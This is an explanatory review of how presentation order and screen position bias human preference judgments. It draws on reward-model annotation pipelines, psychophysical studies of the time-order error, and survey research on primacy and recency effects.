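# Order, position and sequence effects in human preference annotation

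## How preference judgments are collected and where order enters

Preference annotation means recording people's judgments about which of several items is better. Psychologists have used such judgments for measurement since the 1920s, when L. L. Thurstone developed a way to turn many comparisons of two items into a scale. In one of his experiments, people judged which of two statements about capital punishment expressed the stronger attitude. Survey researchers and competition juries rely on similar judgments, and developers of AI systems now collect them by the tens of thousands to teach chatbots which answers people like.

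An annotator's choice can depend on presentation order (the order in which they see or read the items) and on where each item appears on the screen, although ideally it would depend only on the items themselves. Position bias is the tendency to favour an item because of when it is presented or where it appears on the screen.

### From a prompt to a reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical annotation task. The team took each prompt, a user's request to a chatbot, from collections of real conversations. Two different language models from a pool of 17 each write a response. An annotator reads the conversation and both responses, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, and picks one of six grades, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no grade for a tie, but the annotator can reject both responses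 as invalid. Three to five people judge each pair independently and justify their choice in a sentence or two. The team then keeps the three grades that lie closest together. It drops the pair if even these are far apart, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole number.

The resulting label trains a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score AI responses. Developers then use the scores to train the AI system itself. Much of the label's detail is usually discarded before the reward model is trained. Some early projects recorded preferences on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still reduced them to a binary signal for training. The reward model receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no record of which response the annotator read first.

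The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference between their scores. For responses i and j with scores r_i and r_j,

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose r_i is 1.5 and r_j is 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose i in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

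Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, defines the penalty for each comparison as the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice under the current scores. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked i and 1.31 if the annotator picked j. Reducing the total penalty raises the scores of responses that annotators tend to choose and lowers the scores of those they reject.

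The formula has no position term, so it gives 0.73 whether i was on the left or the right. If annotators tend to favour the left and nobody adds a position term to the model, this bias either affects the scores or looks like noise.

### Pairs, ratings and rankings

Pairwise choice is the most common format, and its layouts differ little. The annotation guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) put the query at the top of the page and two texts side by side below it, under the neutral labels "Report 1" and "Report 2", and require annotators to choose one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, annotators could also answer "about the same". In both layouts, the two responses in a pair appear in some order, and so do the successive pairs that one annotator judges. Position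 probably has more influence when a choice is forced, because an annotator who cannot separate two responses still has to pick one.

In the rating format, the annotator scores each item separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators rated responses on several attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. When an annotator sees one item at a time, items have no left or right position, but earlier items can shift the standard the annotator applies to later ones. This matters when researchers turn ratings into preferences by pairing a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one, because the annotator may have scored the two at different times.

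Some designs combine rating with choosing. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) had participants read and rate one response, then another, before saying which they preferred. The experimenters therefore set the order in which participants read the responses.

Ratings and direct choices mostly agree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference between two responses and the difference between their separate helpfulness scores. But when the two scores were equal, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. The paper takes this as evidence that comparison picks up finer differences than rating does. That is plausible, but a small position effect could also decide the choice when two responses are this close.

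In a ranking task, annotators order several items at once. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split every ranking into pairs. K responses give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of four yields 6 and a list of nine yields 36. Position matters more in a list than in a single pair, because any advantage the top response in a list of nine gets from its position affects all eight pairs that include it.

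### Four influences that tend to coincide

An annotator's answer can depend on the order of responses within a pair or list, their position on the screen, the items the annotator judged earlier, and the time already spent on the task. These influences are easy to confuse because several of them change together in an ordinary session. For example, people often read the response on the left first, and an annotator's 150th comparison comes late in the working day as well as after 149 others.

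*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) told workers to open the answer from "System A" and then the one from "System B". In such a display, an advantage for A could come from its label, the position of its button or being read first.

Each influence needs its own precaution. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, describes a protocol in which every annotator makes 200 side-by-side comparisons. The researchers randomized the side of each model for every comparison, shuffled the order of the comparisons separately for each group of annotators, and allowed breaks to limit fatigue. Randomizing the sides guards against a preference for the left but not against tiredness, which the breaks address. If everyone in a group works through the same shuffled sequence, carryover from one comparison to the next can affect them all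 alike, and a majority vote among them will not remove it.

### Reading makes a sequence out of a side-by-side display

Annotators can't read two responses at once, so they read them in some order even when both are on the screen together. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded that order by blurring all the text except where the mouse pointed. Three hundred people judged ten pairs each, with the sides randomized. They made about two and a half moves between the prompt and the two responses before deciding; looking at all three takes at least two. In 54% of trials they returned to a part they had already left, and in about 18% they went back and forth between the responses. They also skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected.

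"First" and "second" only roughly describe how an annotator reads a pair of responses, and re-reading gives people a chance to correct a first impression. De Langis and colleagues found no tendency to choose the first or the second response, but their blurred display slows readers down and may make them more deliberate than annotators usually are.

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people across 1,800 choices between two images. People divided their gaze evenly until about a second before deciding, then shifted it to the image they chose. They switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times a second when it was high. Which image they looked at first did not predict their choice.

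The side of the screen an answer appears on may affect what people take in. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track people's gaze as they read two chatbot answers. Attention concentrated on the opening words of the right answer and around the top middle of the left one. People also read the left answer faster. Webcam tracking is imprecise, and these reading differences don't show that position changes which answer people choose, but they are one way it could.

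### Defining and testing for an order effect

An order effect occurs when an annotator would have answered differently if the same items had appeared in another order. Nobody can observe both the actual and the counterfactual answer, because a person reads a pair for the first time only once.

Researchers can test for order effects in two ways. The first is to show response A first to a random half of the annotators and second to the other half, then compare how often each half chooses A. The difference estimates the average order effect but doesn't identify which annotators were affected. The second is a swap test, in which the same annotator sees the pair in both orders. An annotator who picks A both times has followed the item, while one who picks whichever response came first both times appears to have followed the position.

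A swap test needs a baseline for ordinary inconsistency, because people sometimes change their preferences regardless of order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68%. The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

Koo and colleagues used random choice as their baseline. Someone who flips a coin will pick the item shown first in both orders about a quarter of the time, and the item shown second equally often. Their 75 human workers, who each saw 15 pairs in both orders, averaged at most 20% for either position. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the workers had a position bias. An annotator with no position bias might pick the better response with probability 0.73 in either order, as in the Bradley–Terry example. If the two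 answers are independent, this annotator picks "first" twice with probability 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20, and "second" twice equally often.

A judge that picks the first position in both orders more often than it picks the second in both orders probably favors the first position. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports this pattern for an automated judge, the language model PaLM 2 L. It chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and 94% of those choices were for the first position.

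Most datasets contain each pair in only one order, so the obvious check is how often annotators chose the first response. A lopsided share proves position bias only if the positions were random. If annotators choose the left response 60% of the time, but the better model was usually on the left, they may simply have preferred the better responses. Wang and colleagues note that the slight lean in their own data could come from uneven placement of the models or from the annotators. Random placement rules out the first explanation because it gives both positions responses of the same average quality. AI researchers adopted it early. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) randomized the order of samples in its final comparisons of two or four texts.

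An even split between positions can also hide a bias. In the picture experiment of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the computer placed the images at random before each choice, and people chose left 50.1% of the time. With 1,800 choices, that result is still compatible with an average lean of about two percentage points, and with larger individual leans that cancel out. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also reports randomized positions and an almost exactly even split for humans, while one AI judge chose the second response more than 60% of the time. Such a split is informative about people only if the positions were shuffled before they judged, because shuffling stored pairs afterwards produces an even split whatever the annotators did.

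Keeping the preferred reply in a fixed position can make test results badly misleading. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that looked accurate when its developers tested it with the preferred reply always first. When they swapped the replies, its accuracy fell to 19.2%, because it had largely learned to favour the first reply.

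### Random error and systematic bias

Unlike random error, systematic bias pushes answers in the same direction each time. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare two equally good responses, A and B. If every annotator chooses at random, A will get about 500 votes, give or take about 30, and its share will settle closer to half as more annotators are added. If annotators instead choose the first response 60% of the time, and A always comes first, A will get about 600 votes. With 10,000 annotators, it will get about 6,000, which makes the wrong conclusion, that A is better, look more certain. If A comes first for only half of the 1,000 annotators, it will get about 300 votes from that half and 200 from the other, for a total of about 500.

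Agreement between annotators does not show whether they chose a response for its content or its position. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect differences of taste or carelessness. But annotators who share a bias towards the first response will agree more often if they all see the pair in the same order.

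## Comparing two things presented one after the other

In 1860 Gustav Fechner reported that when people lift two weights in turn, the order affects which one feels heavier. *Presentation order effects in duration discrimination* (Jamieson and Petrusic, 1975) recounts that Fechner made fewer mistakes when he lifted the lighter weight first. The second weight felt slightly heavier than it should have, so he was more likely to judge correctly when it really was the heavier one.

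The time-order error, named by Fechner, is the systematic over- or underestimation of the first of two equal stimuli presented one after the other. The error is positive if the first stimulus seems greater than the second, and negative if it seems smaller. Fechner's own error with weights was negative, meaning the first weight seemed lighter than the second. Later researchers found time-order errors for loudness, brightness, taste, line length and duration. Much of the modern work uses durations.

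### Order also changes sensitivity

In a typical experiment, one stimulus (the standard), such as a 500-millisecond tone, stays the same throughout. The other (the comparison) varies from trial to trial and may come first or second. Researchers then estimate a threshold, which is roughly how much the comparison must change before people notice reliably. It is usually measured as half the difference between the comparison duration that people call longer on 25% of trials and the one they call longer on 75%.

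This threshold often depends on whether the standard or the comparison comes first. Psychologists call the difference the Type B effect. It is negative if the threshold is smaller when the standard comes first, which means people are more sensitive in that order. On a graph of how often people call the comparison longer, a time-order error shifts the curve sideways, while a Type B effect changes its steepness.

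Lillie Martin and Georg Müller noticed the effect with lifted weights in 1899, but it attracted little interest for about a century. In *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024) pooled the experiments that reported separate thresholds for the two orders. The average effect was −0.61 standard deviations for durations, but for standards shorter than half a second it was −0.23, with a confidence interval that included zero. For other stimuli the average was −0.86, though this figure comes from only six studies. In *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*, Sierra, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2022) also found a difference in accuracy. People who were always given a 120-millisecond standard first were right on 84.4% of trials, against 79.8% for a group always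 given it second.

A Type B effect is a problem for the simplest theory of comparison, which goes back to Thurstone. In that theory, people subtract one sensation from the other and answer according to the result. A bias towards one answer can shift the curve sideways, but it can't make the curve steeper in one order than in the other. The Bradley–Terry model also uses only the difference between two scores, so it has the same limitation.

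### The sensation-weighting model

Åke Hellström's sensation-weighting model keeps the subtraction but changes what people subtract. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, write it as

d = u{[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)ψᵣ₁] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)ψᵣ₂]} + b.

Here d is the difference a person experiences, and a positive d means that the first stimulus seems greater. The two stimuli produce the sensations ψ₁ and ψ₂. The reference levels ψᵣ₁ and ψᵣ₂ are the magnitudes a person has come to expect in each position, largely from earlier stimuli. The weights s₁ and s₂ determine how much each sensation counts relative to its reference level. A weight of 1 leaves the sensation as it is, a weight below 1 pulls it towards the reference level (assimilation), and a weight above 1 pushes it away (contrast). The scale factor u converts the result into the units of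 the judgment, and b is judgment bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the sensations.

Because impressions are noisy, combining one with a reasonable expectation is often more accurate than relying on the impression alone. Hellström and colleagues suggest that people adjust the weights to improve their comparisons.

To see where the time-order error comes from, suppose that the two stimuli are equal, so ψ₁ = ψ₂ = ψ, and share a reference level ψᵣ. The part in braces becomes

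s₁ψ + (1 − s₁)ψᵣ − s₂ψ − (1 − s₂)ψᵣ = (s₂ − s₁)ψᵣ − (s₂ − s₁)ψ,

which gives

d = u(s₂ − s₁)(ψᵣ − ψ) + b.

Without judgment bias, a time-order error therefore occurs only when the weights are unequal and the stimulus differs from the reference level. If the second stimulus has more weight, the error is negative for stimuli above the reference level and positive for stimuli below it.

In one of the 2020 experiments, the estimates for 1,000-millisecond intervals between flashes of light were about 0.43 for s₁, 0.73 for s₂, 864 milliseconds for the reference level and 15 milliseconds for b. Measuring d in milliseconds makes u equal to 1. The first interval then counts as 0.43 × 1,000 + 0.57 × 864, or about 922, and the second as 0.73 × 1,000 + 0.27 × 864, or about 963. The difference is −41, and adding the bias of 15 gives −26, so the first of two identical intervals seems shorter. To make them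 feel equal, an experimenter would have to lengthen the first by about 60 milliseconds (26 / 0.43) or shorten the second by about 35 (26 / 0.73).

The same weights produce the Type B effect. The first interval has a weight of 0.43 and the second a weight of 0.73, so people need a larger change in the first to notice it. In this example, the threshold is about 270 milliseconds when the first interval varies and 160 when the second does. These numbers are illustrative, because the fitted model explained only 15% of the variation in individual measurements.

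### Two narrower models

The sensation-weighting model grew out of a model by Walter Michels and Harry Helson (1954), in which people compare the second stimulus with a blend of the first stimulus and an adaptation level. The adaptation level is a weighted average of all the stimuli of that kind they have experienced, with recent ones counting more. The second stimulus is not blended with the adaptation level, so the Michels–Helson model is the sensation-weighting model with s₂ fixed at 1.

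The internal-reference model also leaves the second stimulus undiluted, but it specifies how the reference changes from trial to trial. On trial n, the reference is

Iₙ = g·Iₙ₋₁ + (1 − g)·X₁,

where X₁ is the first stimulus of the pair and g, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the old reference. People then compare Iₙ with the second stimulus. If g is 0.3, making the first tone 50 milliseconds longer moves the comparison by only 35 milliseconds, while making the second tone 50 milliseconds longer moves it by the full 50.

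Karim, Harris and colleagues (2012), in *Prior and Present Evidence*, found a pattern that all three models can explain. Sixty people compared pairs of vibrations that averaged 34 cycles per second across the experiment. They did better when the first vibration lay between the average and the second, as when 36 came before something faster. The memory of the first vibration apparently drifts towards the average, which moves a remembered 36 away from the faster vibration. In the reverse order, the faster vibration drifts towards the 36, making the two harder to tell apart. Order had a larger effect on accuracy than the difficulty of the comparison (51% against 22% of variance, on a measure that assesses each factor separately). But the researchers adjusted the difficulty to each person's ability, so the gap between these percentages partly reflects the difficulty levels they chose.

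The models differ on Type B effects. The Michels–Helson and internal-reference models allow only negative effects or none, because they can never give the first stimulus more weight than the second. The sensation-weighting model allows effects in either direction. The models also differ on the time-order error, which the internal-reference model can produce only by adding a response bias. Ellinghaus and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the internal-reference model, accept that only the sensation-weighting model truly explains this error.

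### Moving the error by mixing durations

Hellström and colleagues tested their model in three experiments with standards of 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 milliseconds. On each trial, people heard or saw two intervals separated by 900 milliseconds and pressed a key to indicate which was longer. The first experiment used bursts of noise and included 61 people in the analysis. The second used silent intervals between flashes, with 50 people. In both, each block of trials used a single standard.

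The first interval lost influence as the durations grew. For the flashes, the weight ratio s₁/s₂ fell from 1.15 at 100 milliseconds to 0.60 at 1,000, and the time-order error shifted in the negative direction. That fits the model, but the researchers had estimated the weights from the same data.

In the third experiment, a more demanding test, another 65 people judged intervals between flashes, but each block now mixed two standards, either 100 and 215 milliseconds or 464 and 1,000. People could no longer expect one particular duration for the first interval, so the researchers assumed they would expect something in between, about 147 milliseconds in the block with the two shorter standards. This expectation should make a first interval of 100 milliseconds seem longer and one of 215 seem shorter. It should affect the second interval less, because by then people have a better idea of which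 standard to expect. The time-order error should therefore rise for the shorter standard in each block and fall for the longer one.

| Standard (milliseconds) | Predicted shift in time-order error (% of standard) | Observed shift (% of standard) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +11.0 | +5.2 |
| 215 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| 464 | +15.9 | +6.0 |
| 1,000 | −12.6 | −8.7 |

All four shifts were in the predicted direction, but three were clearly smaller than predicted. Hellström and colleagues suggest that reference levels may be harder to move within one experiment than they had assumed. The result is still good evidence that a time-order error depends on what else people have been judging.

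The evidence for positive Type B effects is weaker. The third experiment found a clear one at 100 milliseconds, and Hellström's group had reported others with very short sounds. Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, looked for them in 160 people, using standards of 80 and 500 milliseconds, gaps of 200 and 900 milliseconds, and both lit and unlit intervals. The effect was negative in all eight combinations. They suspect that the earlier positive effects came from the method, which adjusted the comparison after every answer. With a very short standard, the comparison can approach zero before it reaches the target duration, and a sideways shift of the curve can then look like a change in steepness. This produced spurious positive effects in their simulations of the internal-reference model. The simulations don't show that the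 same thing happened in the earlier experiments, but for now it seems safer to assume that the second stimulus usually has more influence than the first, and to treat the reversal as unproven.

### Perception or response bias?

A negative time-order error could mean that the second stimulus really seems greater, or that people prefer to press the button marked "2".

Jamieson and Petrusic separated these possibilities by changing the question. A screen showed the word "shorter" at the start of half the trials and "longer" at the start of the others, and participants chose the interval that fitted. A preference for button 2 would make the second interval seem longer on "longer" trials and shorter on "shorter" trials, so the error would change sign with the question, but it didn't. One participant compared intervals of 5,015 and 5,515 milliseconds. When the shorter came first, this person was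 right on 100% of "shorter" trials and 94% of "longer" trials. When the longer came first, the figures were 38% and 19%. Participants did have button preferences, but these were too small to reverse the error. Across the paper's experiments, 22 of 23 people had negative errors for durations near five seconds with a half-second gap.

This rules out a simple button preference, but people could still have a habit of calling the second interval longer when in doubt, whichever question they were asked. Jamieson and Petrusic thought such a habit unlikely because nearly everyone would have to share it, and because the error shrank with longer gaps between the intervals. With a half-second gap, people were right 86% of the time if the shorter interval came first and 40% if the longer did. With an eight-second gap, they were right 79% and 59% of the time. This shrinking error also counts against the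 idea that the first interval simply fades from memory, since fading should make the error worse as the gap grows.

In their next paper, *Pairing effects and time-order errors in duration discrimination*, Jamieson and Petrusic (1975) asked people to reproduce four-second durations instead of choosing between two answers. People underestimated the first duration of a pair and overestimated the second, relative to durations presented alone. A preference for one answer over the other seems unlikely to cause these errors.

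The main reply is that order effects can come from how people guess when they can't tell. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that observers are sometimes undecided and that an experiment with only two answers forces them to guess. Suppose people judging which of two tones is longer hear two of equal length. They are undecided on 40% of trials and otherwise answer "first" and "second" equally often, 30% each. If three-quarters of their guesses are "second", that answer's total is 60%. The data look the same as if the second tone had seemed longer, although the excess comes entirely from guessing. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana therefore recommend a third response for indecision, an option that was common in Fechner's time.

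The third response is sensible, but their model can't settle the dispute by itself because it assumes that a stimulus produces the same sensation in either position. It therefore treats any difference between orders as a bias in the decision, even if the sensation really changed.

Perceptual processes and judgment biases probably both contribute. Hellström and colleagues include judgment bias in their model and find that it explains much of the variation between people, but less of the average error. *Duration discrimination* (Schumacher and Voss, 2023) likewise concludes that perceptual processes contribute but that decision biases remain possible. The mixed-duration result is the hardest to explain by guessing alone, because people's guessing habits would have to shift in opposite directions for the two standards within a block.

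### From tones to texts

Preference annotators very likely also guess when they are undecided and can't report a tie. A tie option would reveal some of their indecision, but it wouldn't correct a real change in how good the second response seems.

Lack of feedback is another similarity. For durations around 300 milliseconds, Jamieson and Petrusic (1978) found that order effects persisted even after extended practice, but shrank greatly once people learned whether each answer was right. Preference annotators rarely get such feedback because matters of taste have no correct answer, so experience alone may not eliminate their position bias.

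Applying unequal weighting to texts is more speculative, though Hellström and colleagues cite two studies by Englund and Hellström that examined order effects in preferences, including aesthetic ones. If it does apply, position bias could change direction with quality. For example, an annotator might expect responses worth 5 out of 10, and give the first response read a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.9. With no judgment bias and u equal to 1, two responses worth 8 give d = 0.1 × (5 − 8) = −0.3, which favours the second. Two responses worth 2 give +0.3, which favours the first. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the bias could average to zero while still affecting most close decisions. Researchers could test for this by measuring position bias separately for pairs of good responses and pairs of poor ones.

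The size and direction of the laboratory effects don't carry over to preference annotation, since they change even between similar tasks. Mikulan, Bruzzone and colleagues (2017), in *Time-order-errors and duration ranges in the Episodic Temporal Generalization task*, asked people whether two tones were equally long. In one experiment, the average error was +5.7% when the standard tone lasted 300 to 500 milliseconds and −13.8% when it lasted 1.2 to 2 seconds. When they spaced the comparison tones differently, the error was about +24% if the standard came first and −29% if it came second.

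Any effect of memory should also be weaker for texts than for tones, because an annotator with both responses on the screen can reread the first, whereas a tone is gone once it ends. Two responses can also differ in accuracy, style, length and much else, while the tones in these experiments differ in only one respect. An annotator may decide which of these differences matters only after reading the first response, and the models of duration don't describe this.

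## Choosing from a list of answers in a survey

Choosing an answer in a survey is closer to preference annotation than comparing two tones is, because the options are expressed in words. Survey researchers test for order effects by reversing the list of answers for some respondents. A primacy effect occurs when people choose an option more often because it comes early in the list, and a recency effect occurs when they choose it more often because it comes late.

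For decades the results seemed contradictory, as some experiments found primacy, some found recency and many found no effect. Researchers resolved much of the confusion by separating lists that people read from lists that people hear. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed experiments with unordered options, such as a choice between unemployment and inflation as the country's main problem. All the order effects found in studies of printed lists were primacy, while nearly all those in studies of spoken lists were recency. Two studies appear in both groups, which makes it less likely that differences between the questions explain the contrast.

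### Settling for an acceptable answer

Krosnick explains both patterns by satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A careful answer takes four steps. The respondent interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and finds the option that matches that judgment. In weak satisficing, people take all four steps but put less effort into each. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgment, and pick an answer that looks reasonable or pick at random.

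Krosnick attributes order effects to the weak form of satisficing. People tend to look for reasons in favour of whatever option they are considering, and since survey options are usually sensible, they can find a reason or two for almost any of them. The early options on a printed list have an advantage because people start at the top. By the time they reach the later options, thoughts about the earlier ones distract them, and they may skim the rest or stop at the first option that seems good enough.

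In a telephone survey, the interviewer reads the second option before the listener has time to think much about the first. The longest pause comes after the last option, which is also the freshest in memory, so it gets the most thought. Krosnick still expects occasional primacy with spoken lists, because some people hear the whole list and then go back to the first option they remember.

How much people satisfice should depend on task difficulty, ability and motivation. Complicated wording or a fast interviewer makes a question harder. Ability includes practice thinking about the topic and already having an opinion on it. Motivation depends on how much people care about the topic, whether they expect the survey to be useful, and how tired they are. The theory therefore predicts the direction of order effects, and also which people and questions should show the largest ones.

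### Thirteen qualities of a child

*An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) tested these ideas in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable for a child to have. The analysis covered 905 people who saw the standard order and 446 who saw the reverse. Reversing the list moves the items at its two ends furthest, so the largest differences between the two groups should appear there.

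| Quality | Place in standard order | Chosen in standard order | Chosen in reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Respondents chose all six items more often when they were near the top of the list. Out of 300 choices made by every 100 respondents, manners, success and honesty received about 111 when they were at the start of the list and 73 when they were at the end. Manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when the order was reversed. Honesty lost 17 points, but its lead was large enough that it still came first.

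When people then chose the three least important qualities, order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that the task had become easier because the list was three items shorter and people already knew it.

The two researchers also compared people by education and vocabulary. One group had no more than a high school education and scored 6 or less on a ten-word vocabulary test. The other had at least some college and scored 7 or more. All six qualities in the table showed a significant order effect in the less educated group, but only one did in the more educated group. Unequal sample sizes explain part of this contrast, but for four of the six qualities the effect was also substantially larger in the less educated group.

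Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge in a footnote that assignment to the two orders was not purely random, since the people who saw the standard order were better educated. They argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. The argument is convincing for manners, because better-educated people tend to value manners less, yet the better-educated group chose that answer far more often. It doesn't work for "is a good student", where the difference in education would push the results in the same direction as the order effect, though probably not by much.

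Order had less influence on the general pattern of values. In both versions, the answers showed the same contrast between valuing self-direction, such as good judgment and curiosity, and valuing conformity, such as obedience and manners. But order may have affected the correlation between conformity and income, which was −0.27 in the standard order and −0.46 in the reversed one, a difference just short of statistical significance.

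Satisficing should produce the most primacy in a long list of attractive qualities like this one, so shifts of 15 points are probably unusual.

### Two options over the telephone

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed the largest collection of experiments on spoken questions, 548 from telephone surveys that the Gallup Organization ran between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, and a random half of the respondents heard them in one order and the rest in the other. The order effect was the percentage who chose an option when it came last minus the percentage who chose it when it came first.

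The average effect was 2.19 points in favour of the last option. Significant recency effects appeared in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%, which is no more than chance would produce. The average could arise if about one respondent in 46 always chose the last option and everyone else ignored the order, or if every respondent slightly favoured the last option.

Most of the experiments found no significant effect, but a single experiment of this size can easily miss a small one. The average sample was 853 people, or about 427 for each order. If opinion is evenly divided, the difference between the orders has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a true shift of 2 points will usually go undetected. Many of the earlier studies that found no effect may also have been too small to detect one.

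The effect was smaller among people with more education, much as the theory predicts. It averaged 2.89 points among people who hadn't finished high school, 2.62 among those with a high school education and 0.57 among those with at least some college.

Recency effects were also larger for harder questions. Holbrook and colleagues measured each question's difficulty as the average of three scores from 0 to 1, for its number of sentences, sentence length and word length. For each 0.1 increase in difficulty, the recency effect was about 1.8 points larger. The increase was 2.8 points in the least educated group and only 0.1 in the most educated group. Recency effects were also larger when the options were full sentences instead of single words, and when the question came after many others.

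The recency effect also varied with the wording of the question. Some questions sound complete before the interviewer has read any options, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Listeners may begin to answer after the first sentence and then take the first option that fits. The recency effect was about 1.5 points smaller for these questions than for ones with wording such as "Which of the following", which signals that options are coming. To check this explanation, the researchers timed interviewers' pauses in recordings of other interviews. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of one question that sounded complete, and for 0.32 seconds between the options of another question that didn't. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two questions and the difference was only marginally significant.

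These surveys randomized only the order of the options. The harder questions may have differed from the easier ones in other ways, such as their subject, so the evidence on difficulty and question form is weaker than the evidence for the average order effect.

### Long questions about unfamiliar subjects

*Asking about Complex Policies* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2025) found a primacy effect in more recent experiments, which asked 6,291 people for their opinions on 40 issues before the US Supreme Court in surveys spread over three years. Options gained an average of 2.8 percentage points when they were at the top of the list. The effect was larger for long questions and for people who knew little about the subject, and the two factors reinforced each other. For people with little knowledge answering long questions, the paper's model predicted an effect of 17.4 points.

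Education and the complexity of the question made no difference to the effect, which seems to contradict the telephone results. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because two of the three measures in the telephone study's difficulty score concern length, and knowledge of the Court probably predicts someone's ability to answer these questions better than years of schooling does. Jessee and colleagues advise survey writers to keep questions short, even if a longer version would use simpler language.

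If preference annotation works in the same way, position bias should be worst when annotators compare long responses on subjects they know little about.

By the same reasoning, order should matter least when people already have an answer. *Evaluating recognition and recall formats of social network surveys in physics education* (2025) describes surveys in which students picked, from a list of names, the classmates they had interacted with. Even though such lists can be long, the order of the names rarely mattered across 27 introductory courses, and the few significant effects may have been due to chance. In a similar case from Krosnick's review, a strong recency effect disappeared once earlier questions had got people thinking about the topic.

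### Which options people read

Satisficing theory assumes that people pay less attention to the later options on a printed list. *Eye-Tracking Data* (Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2008) tested this directly by recording people's eye movements during a web survey, and found that they looked longer at the first few options than at those near the end.

*Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking* (Höhne and Lenzner, 2015) studied six-option rating scales that ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" or the reverse. The study had usable eye recordings from 75 people. On vertical scales, people looked at the top three options more often than the bottom three (2.5 against 1.8 times in one direction, and 3.0 against 1.5 in the other), and most never looked at the last option. On horizontal scales, they looked mainly at the middle.

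Reversing the scale didn't significantly change the answers, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Höhne and Lenzner estimate that they would have needed about 500 people to detect a difference of the size they observed on vertical scales.

They also found that people who looked longer at the first half of a scale were more likely to choose an option from it, and they take this as support for satisficing. But survey respondents may also look longer at an option because they have already decided on it, just as people's gaze moved to the picture they were about to choose in the image experiment of Papadopoulos and colleagues. Respondents who leave options unread aren't always answering carelessly, either. Someone who has read "agree strongly" and "agree" can guess how the scale continues, which isn't possible with a list of unrelated options.

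Experiments comparing devices have generally found order effects of similar size on phones and computers. A larger primacy effect might be expected on phones because people may have to scroll to see the later options.

### Rating scales

On rating scales, unlike other lists, people tend to favour the start even when they hear the options. Krosnick suggests that many people's opinions cover a range of a scale rather than a single point. If they go through the options in order and take the first one within their range, their answers will lean towards the start. Another explanation is that people anchor on the first point and don't move far enough from it.

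Reversing the order of a scale usually shifts the average answer only slightly. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* lists ten studies of reversed scales, and in nine of them the average moved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, analysed a 2014 experiment in which about 3,000 members of a Dutch web panel answered 15 questions, and most answered them again a month later. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.567 when the original scale began at the high end and 0.551 when it began at the low end. That gap equals about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

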